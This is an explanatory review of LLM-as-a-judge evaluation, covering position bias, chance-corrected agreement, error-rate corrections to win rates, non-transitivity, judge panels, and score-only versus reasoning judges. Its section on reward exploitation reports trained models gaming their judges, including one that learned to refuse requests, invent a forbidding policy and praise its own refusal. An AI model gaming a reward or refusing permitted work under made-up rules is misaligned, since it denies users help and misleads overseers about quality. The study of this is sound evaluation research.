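Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between raw agreement and kappa to chance agreement, but chance can explain only a small part of it. If A, B and tie were equally common outcomes, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. The raw agreement leaves out pairs that people called ties, but kappa seems to include them, so much of the gap probably comes from judges naming a winner where people saw none. On RewardBench, where every pair has a winner, the average gap was 10 points, about what the correction for chance alone would produce.

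A judge's rank also depended on the test. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench and the second-lowest on JudgeBench. The judges' kappas were close together on MT-Bench, from 0.38 to 0.51, but ranged from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 picked the correct JudgeBench answer about 96% of the time, whereas many strong judges of 2024 did little better than guess.

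Two judges gave nearly the same verdicts when given the same prompt repeatedly, yet both had a marked position bias. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for repeat reliability, but the first slot's win rate was 19 points away from 50%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 0.988 and 12.5 points. Both ran at temperature zero, where a judge that always chose the first slot would have perfect repeat reliability.

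Norman and colleagues suppressed thinking in models that normally reason before they answer, so these models may behave differently with thinking on. They also found almost no correlation between verdicts and differences in answer length (below 0.011 for all 21 judges). Measuring this correlation is a weaker test of length bias than padding an answer, because a judge's response to useful extra detail can mask its response to filler.

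### How the treatment of inconsistent pairs changes a win rate

Suppose a judge compares models X and Y on 100 easy pairs, where one answer is clearly better, and 100 hard pairs.

| Outcome | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| X wins in both orders | 66 | 14 | 80 |
| Y wins in both orders | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| X wins once, Equal once | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Y wins once, Equal once | 2 | 8 | 10 |
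| Reversal | 6 | 44 | 50 |

The three common rules give three win rates for X:

- Dropping the 80 inconsistent pairs gives 80 wins out of 120, or 66.7%.
- Counting them as ties gives (80 + 40) / 200, or 60.0%.
- Averaging the two verdicts gives (80 + 15 + 2.5 + 25) / 200, or 61.3%.

Dropping inconsistent pairs favours X here because most of them are hard, and X does badly on hard pairs. Half of the original pairs are hard, but only 36 of the remaining 120 are. If the remaining easy and hard pairs had equal weight as groups, X's win rate would be 59%. Dropping inconsistent pairs would instead disadvantage a model that does better on hard pairs than on easy ones.

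With real judges too, the pairs that get consistent verdicts tend to be the easier ones. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had LLMs compare documents for relevance to a search query and counted contradictory verdicts as ties. Between about 24% and 45% of pairs ended as ties, with more ties when the documents were closer in relevance. Accuracy was 85% to 93% on the remaining, easier pairs. Averaging the judge's probabilities across the two orders would have settled few of the ties. On around three quarters of them, the judge's confidence was above 0.95 in both contradictory verdicts, so the average would be close to 50%.

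### Correcting a win rate for the judge's errors

None of these rules helps if the judge prefers the wrong answer in both orders. A developer who knows how often that happens can correct the win rate with some algebra. Let *θ* be the share of pairs on which people prefer X. Let *q*<sub>1</sub> be the judge's accuracy on those pairs, and *q*<sub>0</sub> its accuracy on the pairs on which people prefer Y. The judge's win rate for X is then

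$$p = \theta q_1 + (1 - \theta)(1 - q_0)$$

and solving for *θ* gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of the pairs that X should win and 70% of those that Y should win. If X wins 60% of the judge's verdicts, the corrected win rate is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 50%, so X's whole lead came from the judge's errors.

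To estimate the two accuracies, the developer needs pairs that both people and the judge have assessed, with enough wins for each model. The judge should assess these pairs the same way it assesses the other pairs, in both orders and with the same rule for conflicting verdicts. The basic formula does not allow for ties, but Lee and colleagues describe a version with more than two outcomes.

Correcting a judge's win rate can take more human labels than measuring the rate without a judge. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels produce a confidence interval narrower than 10 points, but the corrected rate in that example is zero, where the interval is unusually short. For a rate of 50% and the same judge, their formula requires about 640 labels to reach that width, even with unlimited judge verdicts. Asking people directly would take about 385.

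When the win rate is near 50%, the corrected judge beats direct human labelling only if it is right on at least about 85% of the pairs for each side. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous models, and none was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

With GPT-4.1-mini as judge, the correction reduced bias, bringing the estimated win rates of six older models closer to the human ones. The 95% confidence intervals contained the human win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

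### When the correction makes things worse

Correcting every model's score with the same judge error rates can make a comparison less accurate, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Mistral Large marked two models' answers to biology questions as right or wrong. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33.0 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

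This happened because the judge assessed Qwen's answers much more accurately than Gemma's. The formula's denominator, *q*<sub>0</sub> + *q*<sub>1</sub> − 1, is Youden's *J*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. *J* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. Dividing by a small *J* magnifies any mistake in the error rates. Using separate error rates for the two models removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points.

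These judges marked single answers, but pairwise win rates carry the same risk. A judge that favours long answers will identify a model's wins more accurately when that model writes more than its opponent than when it writes less. Its error rates therefore depend on which models it compares.

An alternative, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human result on a labelled sample, then adds the judge's average on all the answers minus its average on that sample. If the judge is poor, a refined version gives this adjustment little weight and relies on the human labels. In the biology test, the refined version correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14.9 points instead of 4.8. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared the two approaches on win rates and also found that this kind of method had its largest advantage when *J* was small.

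The drawback is that the developer needs new labels for each model. Lee and colleagues say prediction-powered inference can be biased if the true win rate differs between the labelled sample and the full test. They say the error-rate correction still works in that case, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler advises reporting *J* for each model and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between models.

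The human labels contain errors too. According to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), if they are treated as the truth, the judge's estimated accuracy measures its agreement with one annotator. A further correction is possible only if the annotators' error rates are known and their mistakes are unrelated to the judge's.

### Combining many model verdicts with a few human ones

*DIAL* uses human comparisons to adjust a ranking built from many judges' verdicts. It fits a Bradley–Terry model to each judge's verdicts, with a score for every model in the ranking and a term for the judge's order effect. It then finds the pattern of scores that the judges share. In the simplest version, it uses the human comparisons to estimate one number, how strongly people's choices follow that pattern.

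With 20 models, only that one number has to be estimated, instead of the 19 needed to rank them from human comparisons alone. If the shared pattern is right, the expected excess error in predicting human choices is about one nineteenth as large. But a single number can only scale the gaps between models in the judges' ranking or reverse the whole ranking. It can't move one model past another while leaving the rest in place, so a bias that all the judges share would remain.

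An adaptive version also lets the human comparisons change the shared scores. It chooses how much weight to give the judges by estimating how well each possible weight would predict a human comparison left out of the fit.

The researchers collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges in both orders. On Chatbot Arena data with 20 models, human comparisons alone gave usable scores in every trial only when there were 800 or more. With all the judges' verdicts, both versions of DIAL closely matched a separate human ranking using fewer than 800 human comparisons. When the researchers kept only 2,000 judge verdicts, adding human comparisons hardly improved the simple version but did improve the adaptive one.

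DIAL also still worked when the judges saw nearly every pair in the same order, which made a pooled ranking that ignored order much worse. However, it assumes that each judge's order effect is the same on every pair, and Vardasbi and colleagues' results cast doubt on that.

### Cycles and the choice of opponent

A judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a contradiction called non-transitivity. No ranking can fit such a cycle, even if each verdict holds in both orders. *TrustJudge* (2025) also counts as non-transitive the case in which the judge prefers A to B and B to C but rates A and C as tied.

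Cycles matter for tests that compare every model with one fixed opponent. AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow instructions, compares them all with GPT-4-Turbo. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 models with each other on AlpacaEval's questions. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, verdicts on three models were non-transitive on 4.0% of questions when the models differed widely and 8.5% when they were close. With GPT-3.5 as judge, the rate was 21% to 23% regardless of how much the models differed.

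The models' average win rates contained no cycles, but the ranking still depended on the opponent. GPT-4o ranked above GPT-4-Turbo when both faced Llama-3-70B, and below it when both faced Claude 3 Opus. Only four of the 20 models kept the same rank against every possible opponent. These differences need not all reflect contradictory preferences. The DIAL paper points out that averaging a judge's probabilities over the two orders can produce win rates that no single set of Bradley–Terry scores fits.

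Xu, Ruis and colleagues recommend comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the results. This raised the length-corrected correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 95.0% to 96.4%. The gain is small for the extra comparisons, but they also describe a tournament that needs far fewer and ranks models almost as well.

Position bias caused some of the non-transitivity, but GPT-4-Turbo also gave non-transitive verdicts on questions where all its preferences held in both orders. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced position bias but produced more non-transitive preferences. This may be because a judge that writes new reasons for each pair applies different criteria each time, though the study doesn't test that.

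On SAGE, the test suite in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, the share of pairs with inconsistent verdicts fell by 16.1% when a judge wrote its criteria once per question and used them for every pair.

SAGE has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares all 15 pairs in both orders. Six different models wrote the answers in the easy version, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six in the hard version. SAGE needs no human labels because it measures only how often verdicts change with the order and how many of the 30 verdicts would have to change to give a consistent ranking.

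| Judge | Inconsistent pairs, easy | Inconsistent pairs, hard | Verdicts to change, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% | 7.9 |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% | 6.5 |

The human figures aren't directly comparable, because different people judged the two orders, so they include disagreement between people.

The last column adds little to the one before it, because every pair with conflicting verdicts needs at least one change. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, conflicting verdicts on 25.0% of 15 pairs account for 3.75 of the 4.1 changes, which leaves only about 0.3 for contradictions between pairs.

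### Does inconsistency spoil a ranking?

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) argues that most inconsistency does little harm to a ranking. In a Bradley–Terry model, either verdict is plausible when two items have similar scores, so a reversal is weak evidence about those scores. A wrong verdict on items with very different scores is much stronger evidence, and it distorts the ranking more. Measures such as swap consistency weight both kinds of pair equally.

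They tested this with a simulation in which every judge agreed with people on 60% of pairs. The judges differed only in which pairs they got wrong, and those that made more mistakes on far-apart pairs produced worse rankings. They then had six small judges compare 200 school texts by how easy they were to understand, and 200 student essays by quality. The table shows results for four of the judges on the school texts.

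| Judge | Same verdict in both orders, all pairs | Closest quarter of pairs | Furthest quarter of pairs | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.676 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.691 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.825 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.830 |

Gemma-3-4B reversed most of its verdicts but ranked the texts almost as well as GPT-5.4-nano. Each text took part in many comparisons, so a few clear verdicts per text were enough to rank it roughly.

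Brocai and Becker found no full cycles. In most non-transitive cases, the judge called A and B a tie and B and C a tie, but preferred A to C. That is reasonable if two small differences add up to a noticeable one. The rate of non-transitivity closely followed the rate of order reversals (a correlation of 0.928), so it mostly reflected the judge's difficulty with close pairs.

Across the six judges and two sets of texts, consistency on the furthest pairs predicted ranking quality well, with a correlation of 0.90. Overall consistency had a correlation of 0.56, which was not statistically significant, but with only 12 data points, it may still be a moderately useful predictor. SAGE reports correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9 between its consistency measures and judges' error rates on other tests, but those were errors on individual pairs rather than in a ranking.

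*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reports that inconsistency in comparisons of records from homelessness assessments stayed about the same as the ranking got longer. The result seems to conflict with this account, since inconsistency that came only from close items should become rarer if each added item extends the range of scores, putting more items far apart. But adding more records from the same population would mostly fill in the existing range, leaving the share of close pairs unchanged.

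Brocai and Becker's argument applies best to collections with a wide range of quality. They acknowledge that close pairs matter more on leaderboards of similar models. A developer who compares two versions of one model has few pairs with a large quality difference to rely on.

### Why a panel of similar judges adds little

If a judge is right 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the majority of three votes is right 89.6% of the time and the majority of five 94.2%. But votes from the same model are far from independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimated the correlation between the errors of repeated votes on LLMBar at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges.

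With a correlation of 0.7, the study's formula gives the judge with 80% accuracy only 80.5% with three votes and 80.7% with five. The formula predicted the accuracy of real panels to within two percentage points. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. It is a poor example, though, because it is usually wrong, so independent votes would make its majority verdict less accurate.

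Panels of different models also reduced inconsistency less than they would have if the models' errors were independent. In SAGE, a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B was inconsistent on 24.5% of pairs in the hard set, compared with 25.0% for its best member. A panel of weaker models lowered the share slightly more, from 41.5% to 40.0%. Debate between copies of one model often increased inconsistency. For Qwen3-4B, it rose from 12.9% to 33.4% on the easy set.

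### Replacing the judge

A new judge can change a model's win rate even if the answers stay the same. Suppose people prefer model X to model Y on half of all pairs. The old judge is right on 90% of the pairs X should win and 70% of the pairs Y should win, so it reports a 60% win rate for X. The new judge is right on 70% and 90% respectively, so it reports 40%. X's reported win rate falls by 20 points even though both judges are 80% accurate overall.

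Newer or larger judges are not reliably better either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax releases on four datasets. Only the step from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B brought a clear gain over the previous size or release, and only on two datasets. From the smallest Qwen3 to the largest, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 67.8% on LLMBar but fell from 77.9% to 76.9% on PandaLM, another set of answer pairs.

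A developer who changes judges therefore has to judge the old answers again before comparing results. LangChain and Microsoft, cited by Fiedler, recommend running the new judge on the same human-labelled examples as the old one, which also gives the new judge's error rates without new labels. Norman and colleagues note that providers sometimes update the models they host without announcing it, so the judge can change even when the developer hasn't switched models.

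## When is a single score without reasons inadequate?

A single score is inadequate when someone needs to know what is wrong with an answer or check why it lost. It is often good enough for sorting many answers cheaply. Judges that return only numbers are somewhat more biased than the newest judges that give reasons, but the lack of reasons may not be the main cause of the difference.

### What a number leaves out

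Suppose a hiker asks for a packing list for three days in the mountains, with a weight limit of 9 kg. Answer X lists everything the hiker needs, but the gear weighs 11 kg. The gear in answer Y weighs 7 kg but includes no way to purify water. A pointwise judge gives both answers 8 out of 10.

Suppose a judge gives the same score to two packing lists for a hiker, X, which is 2 kg heavier, and Y, which has no water filter. The equal scores could mean that the lists are equally good, that the scale is too coarse to separate them, or that they have different faults. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each, might break the tie, but it wouldn't show what is wrong with either list. A judge that gave reasons could point out the extra weight and the missing filter, and the hiker could then add a filter to Y.

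A single score also doesn't show where an answer went wrong. Here is a short proof that if 12 divides *n*², then 6 divides *n*:

1. Suppose 12 divides *n*².
2. Then 12 divides *n*.
3. Since 12 is a multiple of 6, 6 divides *n*.

The proof's conclusion is true, but step 2 is false. If *n* is 6, then 12 divides 36 but doesn't divide 6. A lenient judge might give this proof a 9 and a strict one a 3, and a student couldn't tell from either score which step to fix. A judge that gives reasons could name step 2 and offer *n* = 6 as a counterexample, which anyone can check in seconds. The counterexample is valid even if it isn't what decided the judge's score.

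Scoring each step of an answer can locate an error without written reasons. Pan and colleagues distinguish reward models that do this from those that score the whole answer. For example, step scores of 0.97, 0.08 and 0.90 would suggest an error in step 2, but wouldn't show what the error is.

A single score can also be inadequate when the criteria change. A scalar reward model usually learns one general idea of quality from its training pairs. If a company starts requiring replies under 100 words, the model can't apply the new rule unless its developers built it to read criteria. Some score-only judges can read criteria. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave one such judge a list of criteria for each request. Its agreement with a larger reference judge rose from 42 to 61, where 100 is perfect agreement. After they trained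 the judge on the reference judge's scores, the criteria raised agreement only from 88 to 90. *UniCreative* (2026), which trains models to write creatively, uses a pairwise judge that writes new criteria for each request, so a reader can see which ones it used.

Scores also can't represent preferences that form a cycle. Suppose a third of users rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each user is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. In the Bradley–Terry model, a two-thirds preference requires a score difference of ln 2, or about 0.69. The three differences would add up to 2.08, but for any set of scores they must add up to zero:

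$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0$$

The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50–50 split in every comparison. A developer who needs a single ranking loses little, since no ranking can satisfy all three majorities. The loss matters more to a developer who wants to know whether users want different things.

### Judges that return only probabilities

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026) compares eight pairwise judges that give no written reasons with seven LLM judges that write a short explanation before the verdict. The eight are typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Most are LLMs that their developers adapted for this purpose. Of the seven judges that explain their verdicts, two are from 2024 and five from 2026.

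They tested nine biases by changing something that shouldn't affect the verdict. For example, they swapped the answers, added an invented citation to one of them or claimed that most people preferred the worse one. As in the test with identical calls described earlier, the study subtracts the changes that also occur when a judge receives the same prompt twice:

$$\text{excess} = \text{verdicts changed by the alteration} - \text{verdicts changed by repetition}$$

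If the alteration changes 20 of 100 verdicts and chance changes 10%, chance will undo about 2 of the 20 changes and add about 8 among the other 80. The researchers would then see about 26 changes after the alteration and 10 after a repetition, an excess of 16 rather than 20, so the measure slightly understates the bias of inconsistent judges. The study called a judge biased on a test only if the whole 95% confidence interval was above 5 per 100.

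The table shows the excess per 100 verdicts for six of the twelve tests. The last three columns cover the LLM judge Qwen3.8-27B and two typed decision models built from it.

| Alteration | Eight probability-only judges | Five LLM judges of 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | Perplexity Decider | Clef |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped | 8–24 | 1–6 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Majority said to prefer the worse answer | 3–27 | 1–6 | 6 | 26 | 27 |
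| Worse answer credited to a famous model | 2–21 | 1–6 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| One answer rewritten in an emotional tone | 24–39 | 29–38 | 35 | 29 | 29 |
| Invented citation added to the better answer | 8–38 | 26–35 | 29 | 38 | 34 |
| Better answer padded | 2–14 | 10–19 | 10 | 2 | 6 |

The order of the answers biased all eight probability-only judges, a claimed majority biased five, and a famous model's name biased three. None of these biased any of the five 2026 LLM judges. However, all five penalised the better answer for padding, compared with three of the probability-only judges. Averaged over all twelve tests, the median excess was 11.5 for the probability-only judges and 9.7 for the 2026 LLM judges, so the overall difference was small.

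Emotional tone had the largest effect. The test used pairs of correct answers to school questions, one clearer than the other. An LLM rewrote the answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. When the better answer had such a tone, the median accuracy of the probability-only judges fell from 99% to 42%. The median for the 2026 LLM judges fell from 97% to 30%, even though they wrote explanations.

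These drops may overstate the bias. The answers differed mainly in clarity, and a fearful explanation of an arithmetic problem may really be less clear. People didn't judge the rewritten answers, so the study can't show how many of the changed verdicts were mistakes.

The probability-only judges repeated their verdicts more reliably than the 2026 LLM judges when given the same prompt twice. On ordinary user questions, six of the eight repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts, while the LLM judges repeated 91% to 98%. On the original pairs from those questions, the probability-only judges were right 65% to 78% of the time and the LLM judges 72% to 80%.

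### How much do the missing reasons explain?

The typed decision models differ from the LLM judges in size, training and output. Qwen3.8-27B and the two models built from it at least share a base model.

Clef and Qwen changed almost the same share of verdicts after the answers were swapped, 13.9% and 14.8%. Clef seems more sensitive to order because its excess over the changes it made on an identical prompt is 14 points, against 6 for Qwen, but Qwen's excess is lower only because it also changed about 9% of its verdicts when the prompt stayed the same. Perplexity Decider changed only about 8% after the swap. Removing the explanation therefore didn't make these models change more verdicts after a swap.

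The two judges from 2024 both wrote explanations, yet swapping the order of the answers affected them more than it affected nearly all the probability-only judges. This is also evidence against the idea that explanations prevent position bias.

Reasons may matter more for the claimed majority, which swayed both adapted models about four times as much as Qwen. A judge that writes its reasons can consider the claim and reject it. In one example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote that "Popularity is not a measure of accuracy" and chose the other answer. But the adaptation could also have made the two models more trusting of such claims. Asking Qwen for only a letter would help separate these explanations, but the researchers didn't test this.

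One experiment tested whether splitting a judgment into parts would help. The typed decision models answered six separate questions, about accuracy, depth, creativity and so on, instead of judging which answer was better overall. Rewriting an answer in an emotional tone lowered nearly all of its results by similar amounts. The probability that the rewritten answer was the more accurate one fell by 0.25 on average, almost as much as the probability that it was the more helpful one. Separate numbers can therefore look like a detailed assessment while mostly reflecting one overall impression.

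### When a number is enough

The clearest advantage of typed decision models is their low cost. At the median, 1,000 judgments cost about 4 cents with a typed decision model and $1.50 with a 2026 LLM judge, or 37 times as much. Most of the difference is the cost of the LLM judge's explanation. Typed decision models also answered about six times as fast.

Scoring answers separately saves more judge calls as the number of answers grows. Training methods often sample eight answers to each request. Scoring them takes eight calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 56. Comparing every pair in training took Liu, Yu and colleagues about six times as long as separate scoring on the same hardware.

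Written reasons may be unnecessary if a program can check the answer. A program that compares a result with the known solution can return 1 or 0, and anyone can rerun it. However, such a program would still accept the proof above if it checked only the conclusion.

Scoring each answer separately also avoids distortions caused by the other answer. In Tripathi and colleagues' experiments, an assertive tone changed far fewer preferences when judges scored answers separately than when they compared them. J1's pointwise judges, which score answers separately, were not consistently less accurate than its pairwise judges, but both kinds wrote reasons.

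### Order effects in scores

A judge that reads only one answer can still be sensitive to order if its prompt lists the possible scores. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, point out that choosing from descriptions of scores 1 to 5 is like answering a multiple-choice question. They gave six open models the list in ten orders, so that each score appeared in each position twice. A judge unaffected by order would choose each position 20% of the time.

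When scoring summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B instead chose the first more often, at 27.8%, compared with 16.8% for the last. GPT-OSS-120B chose each close to 20% of the time. These judges wrote feedback before each score, so written reasons didn't remove the position bias.

When a prompt asked for several scores at once, the order of the criteria also had a statistically significant effect on the scores in 58 of 60 tests. In the largest case, Qwen3.5-9B's average score for one criterion changed by 0.80 points on the five-point scale.

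Such shifts can change which answer wins. For 15% to 41% of prompts with four answers, averaging over the ten orders gave a different winner than ten judgments in the usual order did. Some of these changes probably involved tied or nearly tied answers, where a small shift is enough to change the winner.

Telling the judge to ignore the order hardly helped. Adding a worked example for each end of the scale reduced the order's effect by about a third. Averaging over different orders also improved agreement with people, mainly for the most biased judges. Three orders gave about 70% of the improvement from ten, while judging ten times in the same order gave only 8% of it. The orders can be random, since balanced ones worked no better.

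Scalar reward models have no list of scores to read, so this problem doesn't affect them. But their scores can change when someone rewords an answer slightly, as Pan and colleagues note.

### Which reward do models exploit sooner?

A model in training can find and exploit flaws that barely affect its judge's accuracy on a test set. Researchers call this reward hacking.

In one experiment, a model exploited a scalar reward sooner than it did a pairwise judge that wrote reasons. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained two versions of Qwen3-32B to write, mainly in Chinese. One learned from a scalar reward model trained on 200,000 pairs, the other from a pairwise judge trained on about 10,000 pairs, which wrote criteria and a critique before scoring both answers. Although it was exploited sooner, the scalar reward model was the more accurate judge on a test of creative writing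 (64.7% against 57.5%).

Early in training, the version with the scalar reward started to produce gibberish. Its answers eventually became 45% longer than the other version's and contained about seven times as much text explaining or praising the answer itself. A separate reward model, which Jia and colleagues found to agree well with people, gave it 2.83 and the other version 3.84. But WritingBench, a public benchmark, gave the version with the scalar reward the higher score, so the exploit also worked on that benchmark.

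The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasons. The two judges were trained on different amounts of data and were given different numbers of answers, and Jia and colleagues used a different training algorithm with each. The human evidence is also weak. When the team repeated the training from a model already trained to write, people preferred the pairwise version on 28 of 166 requests and the scalar version on 18, and saw no difference on the rest, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

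Liu, Yu and colleagues kept more of the design the same. They trained Qwen3 judges to imitate the scores of a larger reference judge, gpt-oss-120b. Some judges returned only a score from 0 to 9, while others reasoned first. They then used these judges to train three small chat models.

Every model trained with a score-only judge eventually exploited that judge, and the model's scores from the reference judge fell. Larger judges delayed this but didn't prevent it. Giving the judge criteria for each request didn't prevent it either.

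The models trained with reasoning judges kept improving according to the reference judge, but at least one did so by cheating. Llama-3.1-8B learned to refuse requests, invent a policy that forbade them and add a note praising its own refusal. In creative writing, GPT-4.1 preferred these answers to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. The model had exploited the reasoning judge too, in a way that worked on stronger judges. Pairwise judges gave similar results, with and without reasoning.

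By contrast, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that models reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings when their pairwise judge of creative writing returned only a letter instead of reasoning first. The average gap was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons on the usual Elo scale. Ratings also fell less after the peak with letter-only judges, by 60 points on average instead of 130. However, the judges that reasoned first were more accurate on test pairs.

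The choice of reference judge may explain the conflict. Liu, Yu and colleagues used a reference that reasoned at length, and their successful reasoning judges had learned from its reasoning. Reasoning judges that hadn't learned from it were exploited much like the score-only judges. Raychev and colleagues used a reference that returned only a letter. In both studies, the judges most like the reference seemed to give the best rewards.

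A check with a different judge supports this caution, since that judge preferred the letter-only side in only 42 of 80 comparisons, too few to show a difference. Repetitive writing could also get high ratings. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the letter-only side started with the same line. Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

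Comparison may help even without written reasons. *ReinDriveGen* (2026), which trains a model to generate driving scenes, replaced a pairwise reward with separate scores and left the rest of the training unchanged. The separate scores improved the videos less and sometimes produced visible flaws. The researchers blame the way training rescales rewards within each group of answers:

$$\text{rescaled reward} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{group average}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

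If training subtracts the mean score and divides by the standard deviation, two answers scored 8.01 and 8.00 get +1 and −1, just as answers scored 9 and 1 would. A meaningless difference then influences training as much as a large one. Leaving out the division would avoid this, so the problem lies partly in the training method.

Models can exploit more detailed rewards too. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model was trained on medical questions using a list of criteria. Its score from a separate judge peaked at 31.2% at about step 240, then fell while the training reward kept rising to 72%. *ScalePRM* (2025) found several ways models exploited a judge that checks solutions step by step.

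### Choosing a judge, or using both

| Situation | Suitable judge |
|---|---|
| A program can check everything that matters | The program |
| Many answers need sorting and nobody needs an explanation | A score or probability without reasons |
| Someone will correct the answer or appeal the decision | A judge that gives reasons and quotes the answers |
| The judge must check a calculation or an argument | A judge that reasons first, with a reference solution if there is one |
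| The text contains votes, ratings or model names that the developer can't remove | A current LLM judge, tested with and without them |
| The judge provides rewards for training | Either kind, with regular checks by people or an independent judge |

A developer can also use a cheap judge first and a more expensive one where it is most likely to help. For pairs, this could work as follows:

1. Run a probability-only judge in both orders and average the probabilities.
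2. Accept the verdict if one answer has a probability of at least 0.7 and the decision isn't important.
3. Send the other pairs to an LLM judge that gives reasons, again in both orders.
4. Send pairs on which that judge reverses its verdict to a person, along with a random sample of the accepted ones.

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, about a quarter of verdicts had a probability below 0.7. If the averaged probabilities behave similarly, running 1,000 pairs through the cheap judge and 250 of them through the LLM judge would cost about 83 cents at the study's median prices, compared with $3 for running all 1,000 through the LLM judge. Human checks would add to both costs.

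The threshold needs to be tested for each model because the same probability corresponds to different accuracy in different models. Solar Decide's average confidence in its verdicts was 90%, but only 67% of its verdicts on ordinary user questions were correct.

The same approach works for choosing the best of many answers. With 16 answers, comparing every pair in both orders takes 240 calls. Scoring all 16 and then comparing only the top three takes 16 scores and six comparisons. However, a good answer is never compared if the first judge scores it too low to reach the top three.

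Close calls are a sensible place for extra checking, but they don't include every error. Apart from verdicts changed by an emotional tone or citations on the better answer, about three in five changed verdicts had started with a probability below 0.7. But an emotional tone on the better answer changed about half of even the verdicts that had started above 0.9. A second judge may not catch these mistakes, because the two kinds of judge often fail on the same prompts. When an emotional rewrite changed the verdict of one kind, it also changed the other's about 75% of the time. The random sample in step 4 gives people a chance to find errors that both judges make with confidence.
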